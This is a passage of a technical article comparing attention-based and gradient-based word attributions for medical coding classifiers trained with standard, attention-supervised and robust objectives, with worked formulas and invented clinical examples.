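# Faithfulness of attention and gradient explanations under standard, attention-supervised and robust training

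## What is compared, and why training could matter

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to a document, such as spam or not spam, a topic, or a diagnosis. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's millions of numbers why a document got a particular label. Feature attribution, a common remedy, gives each word of the input a score for how much it influenced one prediction. The scores usually come from attention weights or gradients. Attention weights are the weights with which the model averages its internal representations of the words. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each word's representation.

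Attention and gradient scores often disagree, and either can be wrong. How wrong they are may depend on training, because the same network, trained on the same documents with a different objective, can end up using different words, or using the same words in a way that attention weights show more or less clearly. Medical coding, the assignment of diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital records, is a good setting for studying this because researchers have trained one architecture in several ways and explained its predictions with several methods.

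### One note and one code

An invented discharge note reads, "Admitted with chest pain. History of HTN, takes lisinopril. Discharged home." HTN is clinical shorthand for hypertension, and lisinopril lowers blood pressure. One correct International Classification of Diseases (ICD) code for this note is I10, "essential (primary) hypertension".

The classifier cuts the note into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. An encoder then revises each list using the others, so that the numbers at the position of "HTN" also reflect "History of". For every code, the model computes one attention weight per position, with the weights summing to 1. It averages the revised lists with those weights and turns the average into a probability, say 0.94 for I10. If the probability is above a threshold, the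 model suggests the code.

An attention-based explanation is just those weights. For a gradient-based explanation, one works back from the 0.94 to the embeddings and calculates how fast the probability would change if each embedding shifted slightly. With made-up numbers, and both columns scaled to add up to one, the result might look like this:

| Token | Attention-based score | Gradient-based score |
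|---|---|---|
| HTN | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| lisinopril | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| the full stop after "lisinopril" | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| chest | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| all other tokens together | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The attention weight on the full stop in the example is realistic. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, found that attention often gave high scores to tokens with no letters or digits. They suspect that the encoder stores information about the surrounding text at these positions. If so, the 0.33 correctly shows which position the last layer drew on but is misleading about which word mattered. Attention weights apply to positions after the encoder has mixed their contents, which readers easily forget when the weights are displayed over the original words.

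### Medical coding

Hospitals assign each stay a set of codes for billing, statistics and research. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) puts the combined size of the two American ICD-10 code sets at over 140,000 codes. The sets change every year. *FY 2027 ICD-10-PCS code set and guidelines released*, a notice from ACDIS, a US association for clinical documentation specialists, gives 79,256 procedure codes for discharges from October 2026. ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released* lists 190 new diagnosis codes and 30 deleted ones. These changes matter for any training method that needs people to mark evidence by hand because, as Edin and colleagues point out, each version of each code system needs its own marking.

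Automated coding is multi-label classification, in which a model makes a separate yes-or-no decision on every code from the same text. Most of the experiments use MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised intensive-care records. In the training set that Mullenbach and colleagues took from it, the average discharge summary had 1,485 tokens and 15.9 codes, out of 8,922 possible codes. A complete attribution would give every token a score for every code, or about 13 million scores per summary, but in practice only the scores for the suggested codes matter.

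Explanations matter because a person has to check the suggested codes. For each code a model proposes, such as I10, the coder must still find the passage in a long record that justifies it. Kim and Deng (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, concluded that, given the state of explanation methods, a system more accurate than human coders still needed professional coders working alongside it. Large language models have not removed the need for review so far. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) describes a model that finds most of the relevant codes but proposes too many. The paper treats expert review as essential, including checking that the record supports each code. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) also requires expert review of all code assignments before deployment.

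Hypertension (I10) is an easy code. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny et al., 2025) examines evidence spans, the stretches of text that professional coders marked as the justification for a code. The 133 spans for I10 contained only eight different wordings, including "hypertension", "HTN" and "hypertensive", while the 20 spans for a personal history of nicotine dependence contained 19. I10 is convenient for thinking about explanations, but a method that works on it may still fail on most other codes.

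### Faithfulness and plausibility

Highlighted words can be judged as an explanation by their faithfulness or their plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the two should be kept separate. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. It can be either without being the other. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) gives two examples: an exact account in terms of high-dimensional vectors, which is faithful but which no human can interpret, and a concise plain-language summary, which is plausible but has nothing to do with the model's calculations.

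Word scores can also be implausible or unfaithful. Beckh and colleagues noticed that models sometimes picked out "ACE", from the name of a class of blood-pressure drugs, alongside "hypertension". They see reasons to doubt that a drug counts as evidence for a diagnosis, since doctors prescribe the same drug for different conditions. Coders can settle that question of plausibility, but medical knowledge cannot show whether the model in fact used "ACE". Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

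The difference matters in practice when the model is wrong. Suppose another invented patient has heart failure, takes lisinopril for it and has never had hypertension. The model suggests I10 anyway, because lisinopril and hypertension so often appeared together in its training records. A faithful explanation ranks "lisinopril" highest. The coder looks for a diagnosis, finds only a drug, and rejects the code. If the explanation instead highlights "BP" in the line "BP stable", that looks more like evidence, and a hurried coder may let the code through. This explanation looks better only because it hides the model's reliance on the drug. Edin and colleagues argue more generally that when a model misclassifies or relies on irrelevant features, its explanation can look right only by ignoring the model's actual reasoning.

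This claim is slightly too strong to hold in every case. If a model misses the "no" in "no history of hypertension" and suggests I10, a faithful highlight on "hypertension" will look fine until someone reads the rest of the phrase. In the lisinopril case, though, the two goals conflict, and an attribution method tuned to produce highlights that coders approve of would give the wrong explanation.

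Evaluation against human evidence is weakest for wrongly suggested codes. Nobody has marked any evidence for these codes, so there is nothing to compare the highlights with. Beckh and colleagues note that studies of plausibility have therefore left them out. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human gold labels in tests of faithfulness, arguing that one should be able to explain a wrong prediction just as well as a right one.

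Explanations can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights would accompany the correct outputs, but they would learn nothing about which words the model had used.

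Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for asking how faithful an explanation method is, and for which models and tasks, rather than simply whether it is faithful. Any explanation simplifies the model, so there will always be some input on which it fails. Comparing one method's faithfulness across differently trained models follows this approach.

### How attention became the explanation in medical coding

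The habit goes back to Mullenbach and colleagues and their model CAML. They conjectured that the evidence for a code is in short snippets that could be anywhere in the record and differ from code to code, so they gave each code its own attention weights. This improved the predictions, and the same weights could be used to explain them by showing the four-word stretch with the most weight and five words on either side.

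Mullenbach and colleagues then asked a physician to judge such snippets for 100 predicted codes, alongside snippets from three other methods. The physician marked 46 of CAML's snippets as informative and 22 as highly informative. One of the other methods, which picked the stretch of text most similar to the official description of the code, had 48 marked as informative and 20 as highly informative. The comparison slightly favors this method because it excludes the roughly 12% of cases in which the method found no overlap. The method uses no trained classifier, so its snippets could reflect what CAML did only by luck. The physician still rated them about as highly as CAML's, which shows that ratings of this kind can establish little about faithfulness. Mullenbach and colleagues did not test faithfulness separately.

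Later models kept CAML's basic design and still used attention weights as explanations. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) reports that LAAT (2020) replaced CAML's convolutional encoder with a recurrent one and added a layer to the attention, and that PLM-ICD (2022) put a transformer pre-trained on biomedical and clinical text beneath the same attention layer. The explanations were still mostly evaluated through expert ratings or a few printed examples. Sauvant's master's thesis, *Feature Attribution for Automatic Medical Coding* (2022), objected that several coding models provided attributions but none came with an evaluation of faithfulness. Sauvant also tried Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, and found that it did not readily transfer to the best coding model of the time.

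At least one study of explainable medical coding had assessed faithfulness before Edin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that none had. In *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2022), Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze trained a simple "student" to imitate a complex "teacher". The student is a set of linear models, one per code, each of which adds up fixed weights for the words in the record. It is trained on the teacher's probabilities, not the true codes, and its word weights serve as the explanation of the teacher. One of the teachers was DR-CAML, a variant of CAML that also uses the text of the code descriptions.

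Faithfulness here means agreement between the outputs of DR-CAML and its student on new records. On Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement that runs from −1 to 1, the student reached 0.61, while an equally simple model trained on the true codes reached −0.14. The student matched DR-CAML much less closely on yes-or-no decisions. These were compared using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and superfluous codes and equals 1 for a perfect match. With DR-CAML's decisions taken as the truth, the student scored 0.42 and the model trained on the true codes scored 0.35.

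Comparing outputs tests whether two models give the same answers, but they can do so for different reasons, so it doesn't test attention. For one record with a depression code, DR-CAML's attention picked a passage containing "suicide attempt" and "depression", while the student model picked one about an evaluation by psychiatry. Agreement between their outputs doesn't show which passage is closer to what DR-CAML used. Testing that requires changing the text, for instance by removing the highlighted words and running the model again.

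### Three kinds of training

The compared models differ in what they are trained to do. Standard training uses only each record's codes as supervision. Attention-supervised training also penalizes attention weights that differ from the evidence spans marked by people or another model. Robust training aims to keep predictions stable when the input changes in small or irrelevant ways, such as through noise added to the embeddings or the masking of unimportant words.

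If attention scores are more faithful in one of these models than in another, the reason may be that the model itself has changed. Perhaps the ordinary model needs "HTN", "lisinopril" and thirty other words in combination, while the robustly trained one has learned to use only "HTN". Edin and colleagues chose their robust training methods hoping to reduce dependence on irrelevant tokens. A list of word scores is a crude summary, and it will probably fit a model that uses few words better than one that uses many in combination.

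Alternatively, the model may decide much as before, with only the attention weights becoming easier to interpret. In the example, attention supervision could move the 0.33 from the full stop back to "HTN" without changing which words the prediction depends on. Edin and colleagues suspect that attention supervision works mainly by repairing attention as an explanation method rather than by improving the model's logic. This can be tested with gradient-based scores, which should improve along with the attention-based ones if the model has learned to use better evidence, but stay roughly the same if only the attention weights have improved.

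A difference in faithfulness scores may also come from the measurement alone. The usual tests remove words and record how far the model's output drops. If a model was trained on text with missing words, its output may well drop less whichever words are removed, so an equally good explanation gets a lower score. Li and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when comparing architectures. Removing the most-attended tokens hurt PLM-ICD less than LAAT. This could mean either that PLM-ICD's attention is less faithful or, as Li and colleagues interpreted it, that the pre-trained model is good at recovering the missing information from the remaining words.

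## Training the models to be compared

Edin and colleagues trained one medical coding model in five ways. Two are standard training, which they call "unsupervised" because it uses no marked evidence, and attention-supervised training. The other three are robust training methods: input gradient regularization, adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), and token masking. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

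### The records

The models were trained on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, using Mullenbach and colleagues' split of 47,719 for training, 1,631 for validation (choosing settings) and 3,372 for testing. The evidence spans come from a much smaller collection, *MDACE*, for which Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) hired professional coders to mark evidence in 302 hospital stays, all from that test set. For discharge summaries, they used 181 stays for training, 60 for validation and 61 for testing, because training on 242 had brought little improvement over 181.

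With these 181 summaries added, the training set has 47,900, and fewer than four in every thousand have marked evidence. The rest have no marked evidence to compare the attention with, so for them attention-supervised training is the same as standard training. The four methods that don't use the marked spans seem to have trained on these 181 summaries too, using only the codes, since Edin and colleagues mention retraining these models on the original 47,719 for a separate check. If so, the attention-supervised model trained on the same records as the other models, with extra information about these 181.

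Calling the whole system "unsupervised" is slightly misleading because, as Beckh and colleagues point out, Edin and colleagues still used marked evidence to choose the score above which a token counts as highlighted.

### Why everything else stays the same

Two models can give different explanations because of their encoders, training records, learning rates or chance. Attributing a difference to the training objective requires keeping everything else the same, which earlier comparisons in medical coding often failed to do. *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023), an earlier study led by Edin, reproduced the leading models and found that several had underperformed because of weak configurations, poorly sampled splits and insufficient evaluation. Earlier work had also miscalculated one of the standard accuracy scores, and correcting the calculation doubled the score.

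Small changes in training settings can affect accuracy more than the choice of training method being compared. *PLM-ICD* (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022) describes the model that Edin and colleagues started from. Lowering its learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ made its micro F1 (the F1 score over all decisions on all codes pooled together) about 3% worse. Keeping the learning rate constant, instead of raising it at the start and then decaying it, made the score about 4% worse. Both effects are larger than any accuracy difference that Edin and colleagues found among their five training methods.

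Training with ten seeds makes it less likely that a lucky run will be credited to the architecture. Cheng and colleagues trained Mullenbach and colleagues' CAML model with three different seeds, and the attention from one run matched the marked evidence far better than the attention from the other two.

### The model

The architecture is PLM-CA, short for "pre-trained language model with class-wise cross attention". It keeps the encoder of PLM-ICD and replaces the attention layer.

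The model first splits a summary into N tokens, dropping anything after the 6,000th, and looks up an embedding of D numbers for each. The embeddings form a table X with N rows and D columns. The encoder is RoBERTa-PM, a transformer pre-trained on PubMed articles and clinical notes. Such encoders usually accept at most 512 tokens, but an average MIMIC-III summary has about 2,000 subword tokens. Huang and colleagues therefore split the text into segments of 128 tokens, encoded each one separately and joined the results. *A General Knowledge Injection Framework for ICD Coding* (2025), which reuses PLM-CA, also encodes segments separately and joins them.

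Encoding the text in separate segments of 128 tokens limits how misleading attention can be. The encoding of a full stop can contain information about the surrounding sentences, but not about a diagnosis two pages earlier. A high attention weight on the full stop may therefore point to the wrong word but still to roughly the right passage.

The encoder's output is H, another table of N rows and D columns, with each row now reflecting its context. The attention layer then works as follows:

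K = H · W_key and V = H · W_value

A_j = softmax(C_j · Kᵀ)

ŷ_j = sigmoid(layernorm(A_j · V) · W_out)

For each code j, the model has learned a query C_j, a list of D numbers. It compares the query with each row of K, the keys, to get one score per position. Softmax turns these scores into positive attention weights, A_j, which the model uses to average the rows of V, the values. Layer normalization puts the average on a standard scale, W_out reduces it to one number, and the sigmoid turns that number into a probability ŷ_j.

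In these equations, only the query is specific to a code. The tables W_key and W_value and the output weights W_out are the same for all codes, so the model can give hypertension and pneumonia different probabilities on the same record only by attending to different positions. This is about as favorable a case for attention-based explanations as one could design, except that the attention weights apply to encoded positions and not to the original words. The advantage may not extend even to closely related models. PLM-ICD has a separate output vector for each code, and so does the version of PLM-CA in *A General Knowledge Injection Framework for ICD Coding*. Edin and colleagues warn that their findings on attention may change with architectures that use several attention heads or skip connections in the last layer.

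They replaced the attention layer of PLM-ICD because the model occasionally crashed during training. The old layer passed the encoded text through a tanh function and then applied one row of weights per code. The new layer was more stable and raised micro F1 on the MIMIC-III test set from 59.5% to 60.0%.

Some form of attention per code seems necessary for this type of encoder. When Huang and colleagues removed it from PLM-ICD and made all predictions from a general summary of the text, micro F1 fell from 59.8% to 48.0%. Classifiers that score every code directly remain relevant even though language models can now write out the codes. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) treats these classifiers as the strong baselines that generative models need to catch up with.

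### Standard training

Standard training minimizes binary cross-entropy (BCE). For J codes, with y_j equal to 1 if the record has code j and 0 if it does not, the loss is:

BCE = −(1/J) · Σ_j [ y_j · ln ŷ_j + (1 − y_j) · ln(1 − ŷ_j) ]

Only one of the two terms in the brackets is nonzero for each code. If a patient has hypertension and the model gives that code a probability of 0.94, the code contributes −ln 0.94, or 0.06, before the division by J. At a probability of 0.5, it contributes 0.69. The formula has no term for words or positions, so the model can use any pattern in the text that lowers the loss.

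### Attention-supervised training

Cheng and colleagues added a second term that compares the attention weights with the marked evidence:

Loss = BCE + λ · KL(evidence ‖ attention)

Here λ is a weight chosen in advance, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is not symmetric, and Cheng and colleagues do not state its direction, but it probably runs from the target (the evidence) to the prediction (the attention). Their formula lists attention first, but it also lists the predicted codes before the true ones in the BCE term, so it probably just puts predictions before targets. They also say that they chose KL divergence because it is a term in cross-entropy, which is true of the divergence from the target to the prediction. The opposite direction would make the loss infinite, because it divides by the target, which is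 zero for every unmarked token, and softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

Suppose a note has only three tokens, "essential", "hypertension" and a full stop, and a coder has marked the first two. If the marked tokens share the target equally, the calculation is:

| Token | Target | Attention | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| essential | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 × ln(0.50 / 0.20) = 0.458 |
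| hypertension | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 × ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0 |
| full stop | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The divergence is 0.458. The full stop contributes nothing to it directly, but its 0.30 of the attention is weight that the marked tokens don't receive. The slope of the loss with respect to each score before the softmax is attention minus target, which is −0.30 for "essential", 0 for "hypertension" and +0.30 for the full stop. A training step therefore raises the score of "essential" and lowers that of the full stop. If attention reaches 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, the divergence falls to 0.053.

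A drawback of equal targets is that the loss favors spreading attention across the whole marked span, whether or not the model needs every word in it. Suppose the model needs only the word "hypertension" and attends to the three tokens with weights of 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02. The divergence is then 1.28, nearly three times as high as when the full stop had 0.30, even though these weights look like a good explanation. The loss also penalizes attention to correct evidence that nobody marked, such as a second mention of hypertension further down.

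The attention weights depend on H, so the added term changes the encoder as well as the final layer. The model can keep its predictions accurate while attending to "essential hypertension" either by learning to rely on those words or by using the encoder to move information from nearby words to those positions. Both lower the loss equally well.

Cheng and colleagues tried λ = 2.5 and λ = 5.0 on EffectiveCAN, a convolutional model, and kept 2.5. This gave a micro F1 of 58.5%, almost the same as the 58.4% without attention supervision. Edin and colleagues reused their settings to train PLM-CA with attention supervision, but searched for new settings for each of the robust methods. The attention-supervised model may therefore perform somewhat below its best.

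### Input gradient regularization

The first robust method penalizes the model for being sensitive to its input:

Loss = BCE + λ · ‖∇_X BCE‖₂

∇_X BCE is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, a set of N × D numbers. The double bars with a subscript 2 mean the square root of the sum of the squares of these numbers. The penalty is small if tiny changes to the embeddings hardly affect the loss.

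As Edin and colleagues hoped, the penalty should discourage sensitivity to words that do not help the predictions, because removing that sensitivity does not make the predictions worse. Among useful words, however, the square root of summed squares is lower when the same total influence is spread out. A gradient of 1 on one number gives a penalty of 1, while gradients of 0.25 on each of four numbers have the same total but give a penalty of 0.5. So the method may stop the model from relying on irrelevant words while spreading its reliance more evenly among the relevant ones, which is not quite the same as making it use fewer words.

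The penalty also applies to the gradient of the loss, whereas a gradient-based explanation uses the gradient of one code's output. For a single code, the loss gradient equals the gradient of the sigmoid's input multiplied by ŷ − y. If the model gives a correct code a probability of 0.94, this factor has a magnitude of 0.06, compared with 0.5 at a probability of 0.5. The penalty therefore mostly affects codes on which the model is unsure or wrong, and has less direct effect on the confident, correct suggestions that users will most often see explained.

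### Adversarial training with PGD

Adversarial training looks for small changes that hurt the model's predictions and trains the model to withstand them. The reasoning, which Edin and colleagues take from work on images, is that such changes exploit the model's reliance on fragile, irrelevant features. Words cannot change by tiny amounts, so the method adds noise δ to the embeddings. It has two steps for each batch of records:

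1. Find the noise δ* that makes BCE(f(X + δ), y) as large as possible, while no number in δ is larger than ε or smaller than −ε.
2. Update the model to lower BCE(f(X), y) + λ · BCE(f(X + δ*), y).

The function f is the model, and ε is the limit on the noise. PGD usually enforces such a limit by moving any value that exceeds it back to the boundary after each step. Edin and colleagues instead write the noise as δ = ε · tanh(Z) and search over Z. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the noise cannot exceed the limit. They start with no noise, at Z = 0.

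They chose ε = 10⁻⁵. A RoBERTa-base embedding has 768 numbers, so the noise can move a token's embedding by at most 0.00001 × √768, or about 0.0003. The embeddings of different words are normally much further apart than that, so the noise is far too small to turn "hypertension" into "hypotension", let alone delete the word.

At this size, PGD is closely related to the gradient penalty. For very small noise, the worst choice shifts each number by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which adds about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. With λ = 0.5, the PGD objective is then approximately:

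1.5 · BCE + 0.000005 · ‖∇_X BCE‖₁

The subscript 1 means adding up absolute values. Input gradient regularization with its chosen weight gives BCE + 0.00001 · ‖∇_X BCE‖₂. Both methods penalize the same gradient but measure its size differently. PGD has the smaller coefficient but is not necessarily weaker, because the sum of absolute values can be much larger when the gradient is spread over millions of numbers. The approximation for PGD assumes that the search finds the worst noise.

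### Token masking

Token masking starts with a model that has already completed standard training. Edin and colleagues made two copies of it, a "teacher" whose weights stay fixed and a "student" that continues to learn. For each batch, they first searched for a mask M̂ that hides as much of the input as possible without changing the student's output much:

minimize ‖M̂‖₁ + β · ‖f_s(X) − f_s(masked X)‖₁

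Each entry of M̂ lies between 0, which replaces the input, and 1, which keeps it. The first term sums the entries, which favors hiding more of the input. The second term is the difference between the student's outputs on the full and masked text, weighted by β. The embedding of the mask token, a placeholder used in the encoder's pre-training, replaces hidden content. Rounding the entries to 0 or 1 gives a final mask M that hides around 90% of the features.

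The student then learns to do without them, by minimizing:

‖f_s(X) − f_t(X)‖₁ + λ · ‖f_s(X) − f_s(X masked with M)‖₁

The first term keeps the student's output on the full text close to the teacher's output f_t(X). The second brings the student's output on the masked text close to its output on the full text. The true codes do not appear in the formula, so the student can learn about them only through the teacher.

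Edin and colleagues' mask has a separate entry for each feature, meaning each of the D numbers in each token's embedding, although they describe the method as hiding unimportant tokens. The mask can hide most of a token's embedding and keep the rest, so hiding 90% of the features need not mean hiding 90% of the words. Each record has only one mask, shared by all of its codes, so a word that matters for pneumonia stays visible when the student predicts hypertension.

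Of the three robust methods, token masking most directly rewards the model for relying on little of its input. It also gets the model used to mask tokens, the same placeholders that Edin and colleagues insert when they test faithfulness.

### Settings, cost and accuracy

Edin and colleagues trained every model for 20 epochs (passes through the training set) with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. They chose the settings of the robust methods by random search, trying weights between 10⁻⁶ and 1 and noise limits between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. For token masking alone, they trained a finished standard model for one more epoch, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Any difference between these two models could therefore come partly from the extra training. Training a standard model for one more epoch at the lower rate would have shown whether it did.

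The table gives the settings, the approximate computing time per run on an A100 GPU, and the accuracy, in percent, on the 61 test summaries with marked evidence. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual codes, so rare codes count as much as common ones.

| Training | Chosen settings | Hours per run | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 8 | 67.7 ± 0.3 | 51.6 ± 0.7 |
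| Attention-supervised | λ = 2.5, from Cheng and colleagues | 8 | 67.5 ± 0.4 | 51.5 ± 1.1 |
| Input gradient regularization | λ = 10⁻⁵ | 36 | 68.0 ± 0.6 | 52.2 ± 1.2 |
| PGD | λ = 0.5, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 36 | 68.1 ± 0.5 | 52.1 ± 1.2 |
| Token masking | λ = 0.5, β = 0.01 | 2.5, after standard training | 68.1 ± 0.6 | 51.8 ± 1.5 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations across the ten seeds. Input gradient regularization is slow because each update requires the gradient of a gradient. PGD is slow because it searches for the noise before every update. The fifty runs took about 900 hours in total.

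The accuracy check matters because Edin and colleagues found much better explanations for codes that the model predicted correctly than for codes it missed. If one training method had produced a more accurate model, its explanations might have looked better for that reason alone. Micro F1 was between 67.5% and 68.1% for all five methods, so accuracy is unlikely to explain much of the difference between their explanations. The models could still be right about different codes, which an average over 61 records cannot show.

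Edin and colleagues do not name the measure that their random search used to pick the best settings. If that measure was accuracy, the search may have favored settings too weak to change the model much. If it was agreement with the evidence marked in the validation records, the robust methods used more human annotation than the word "unsupervised" suggests.

### Are the robust models robust?

Edin and colleagues define adversarial robustness as the ability to maintain performance under attack, where an attack is a small change to the input that would not affect a person's judgement. They do not report how their models perform under attack, so "robust" here describes how they trained three of the models. It is unknown whether these three resist attacks better than the standard model.

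The accuracy results give some reason to doubt that robust training had much effect. Edin and colleagues note that earlier studies often found that robustness reduced accuracy, but accuracy did not fall here. The methods may have made the models more robust without reducing accuracy, or they may have barely changed the models, since the penalty weight was 10⁻⁵ and the noise was at most 10⁻⁵.

Comparing the size of the input gradient in the standard and gradient-regularized models on the same test records is a quick check on the gradient penalty. If the gradient is no smaller in the regularized model, the penalty did not work.

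The full test would attack all fifty models. For each model and test record, one would search for the most damaging embedding noise, with more search steps than in training and several random starting points. One would then measure micro F1. Repeating this with noise limits from 10⁻⁶ to well above 10⁻³ would give a curve of micro F1 against noise limit for each training method. Random noise of the same size should serve as a control, since a model may tolerate random noise and still fail under a deliberate attack. The test needs no marked evidence, so it could use all 3,131 summaries left in the MIMIC-III test set after removing the 241 used for training and validation, not just the 61 with marked evidence.

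PGD trains against embedding noise, so it would be wise to test the models on changes to the text as well. One could replace "hypertension" with "HTN", introduce spelling mistakes, or delete sentences irrelevant to a code. A professional coder would confirm that the correct codes stay the same. Deleting irrelevant sentences would be the fairest test of token masking, which does not involve training on noise.

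Edin and colleagues released their code and model weights, so researchers with access to MIMIC-III could run these tests without training any models. If the robustly trained models lose less accuracy than the standard ones, robustness is a possible cause of any difference in their explanations. If they lose just as much, the cause must be something else in the training, or chance.

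## Computing attention-based and gradient-based scores

Edin and colleagues explained the predictions of all fifty models with seven attribution methods. Raw attention, attention rollout and attention times its gradient start from attention weights. Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT work backwards from the output to the token embeddings. AttInGrad, which they introduced, multiplies the raw attention score by the input-times-gradient score.

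In the formulas below, f_j(X) is the model's output for code j, X_i is the embedding of token i, and A_ji is the weight with which code j attends to position i. The example is an invented three-token text, "[ hypertension patient". For the code I10, the model's attention weights are 0.5 on "[", 0.4 on "hypertension" and 0.1 on "patient".

### Raw attention

The raw-attention score of token i is A_ji. The last layer of PLM-CA averages its value vectors with these weights, so a position with almost no weight adds almost nothing. But a position with a large weight can also barely affect the output because of its value vector, which the score leaves out.

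The full stop in the discharge note illustrates a more serious problem. Attention weights belong to encoded positions, and the encoder may have moved the information about hypertension to "[". The training loss does not depend on where the encoder puts this information. Edin and colleagues suspect that the location therefore varies between training runs, which would explain why their attention-based explanations varied so much between seeds.

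Attention weights are imperfect even as a ranking of positions. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) left the encoder unchanged, set one attention weight at a time to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and reran the final layer. Removing the highest-weighted position usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in their hierarchical models, which attend over the sentences of a document, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. They also removed positions one after another until the class changed. In 10 of their 16 models with encoders, this took fewer removals when positions were ranked by gradient than by attention for more than half of the test documents.

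### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout as a way to trace positions back to words. For each encoder layer l, one averages the attention matrix over its heads (the parallel attention computations within a layer) and mixes it equally with the identity matrix I:

Ā(l) = 0.5 · A(l) + 0.5 · I

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries each position's old vector over into the new one. Multiplying the matrices of all L layers gives an estimate of how much of each input token is present at each final position:

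R = Ā(L) · … · Ā(2) · Ā(1)

For PLM-CA, Edin and colleagues multiply a code's attention weights by this matrix, so the scores are A_j · R.

Suppose the encoder has one layer, in which "[" attends to "hypertension" with a weight of 0.8 and to itself with 0.2, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. Averaging the attention matrix with the identity matrix gives "[" a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on "hypertension". The rollout score is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for "[" and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.60 for "hypertension", so the right word now scores higher.

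In a small six-layer model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, Abnar and Zuidema compared last-layer attention with the effect of blanking out each word. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. The gain was much smaller in a pre-trained sentiment classifier, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They warn that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. It ignores the value vectors, normalization and feed-forward layers. In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) add that rollout reduces one token's influence on another to a single number, although that influence is a vector and later layers may use only some of its directions.

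Depth can also make the rows of R nearly identical, so that every final position appears to contain the same mixture of input tokens. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, use a classical result on products of such matrices to show when this happens. In their transformers, which predicted age from metabolic measurements, the rows became more alike with depth.

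If the same happens in PLM-CA, the rows can only converge within one of the encoder's 128-token segments. Rollout would still show how much attention a code gives to each segment, but every code would get the same ranking of the words within a segment. This may partly explain why rollout did far worse than raw attention in medical coding. Classifiers that make all their predictions from one summary token have this limitation whether or not the rows converge. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that, for image models, rollout doesn't depend on which class scores highest.

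### Attention times its gradient

Serrano and Smith also ranked positions by the product of each attention weight and the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Edin and colleagues use the absolute value of the gradient:

score_i = A_ji · |∂f_j/∂A_ji|

This makes sense given the architecture of PLM-CA. Without layer normalization, the logit (the number that the sigmoid turns into a probability) would be the sum over all positions of A_ji · (V_i · W_out). The gradient of the logit with respect to A_ji would be V_i · W_out, so multiplying it by A_ji would give exactly what position i adds to the sum. If V_i · W_out is 0.2 at "[" and 3 at "hypertension", the contributions are 0.10 and 1.20, although "[" has more attention.

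This product includes the value vectors that raw attention leaves out, but it still scores positions, not the words the information came from. If the encoder has moved the information about hypertension to "[", then V_i · W_out is large at "[", and the method will highlight the bracket. Serrano and Smith found that the product often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient alone. They did not treat either ranking as the correct one.

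### Input times gradient

Going all the way back to the embeddings avoids the problem of positions. The gradient with respect to the embedding of "hypertension" includes every route by which that embedding affects the output, including the route through the position of "[". The score is:

score_i = ‖X_i ⊙ ∂f_j/∂X_i‖₂

Here ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number, and the double bars denote the L2 norm, as in input gradient regularization. The idea comes from linear models, where a feature's contribution to the output is its value times its coefficient. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the gradient as the natural counterpart of that coefficient in a deep network.

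A gradient describes a function only near the point where it is taken, and the function may be flat there. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. Something similar could happen in a record that mentions hypertension five times. If an internal feature for hypertension is already at its maximum, a small change to any one mention has no effect, and a less relevant word may get the highest score.

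### Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

Integrated Gradients deals with flat regions by averaging the gradient along a straight line from an uninformative baseline B to the actual input:

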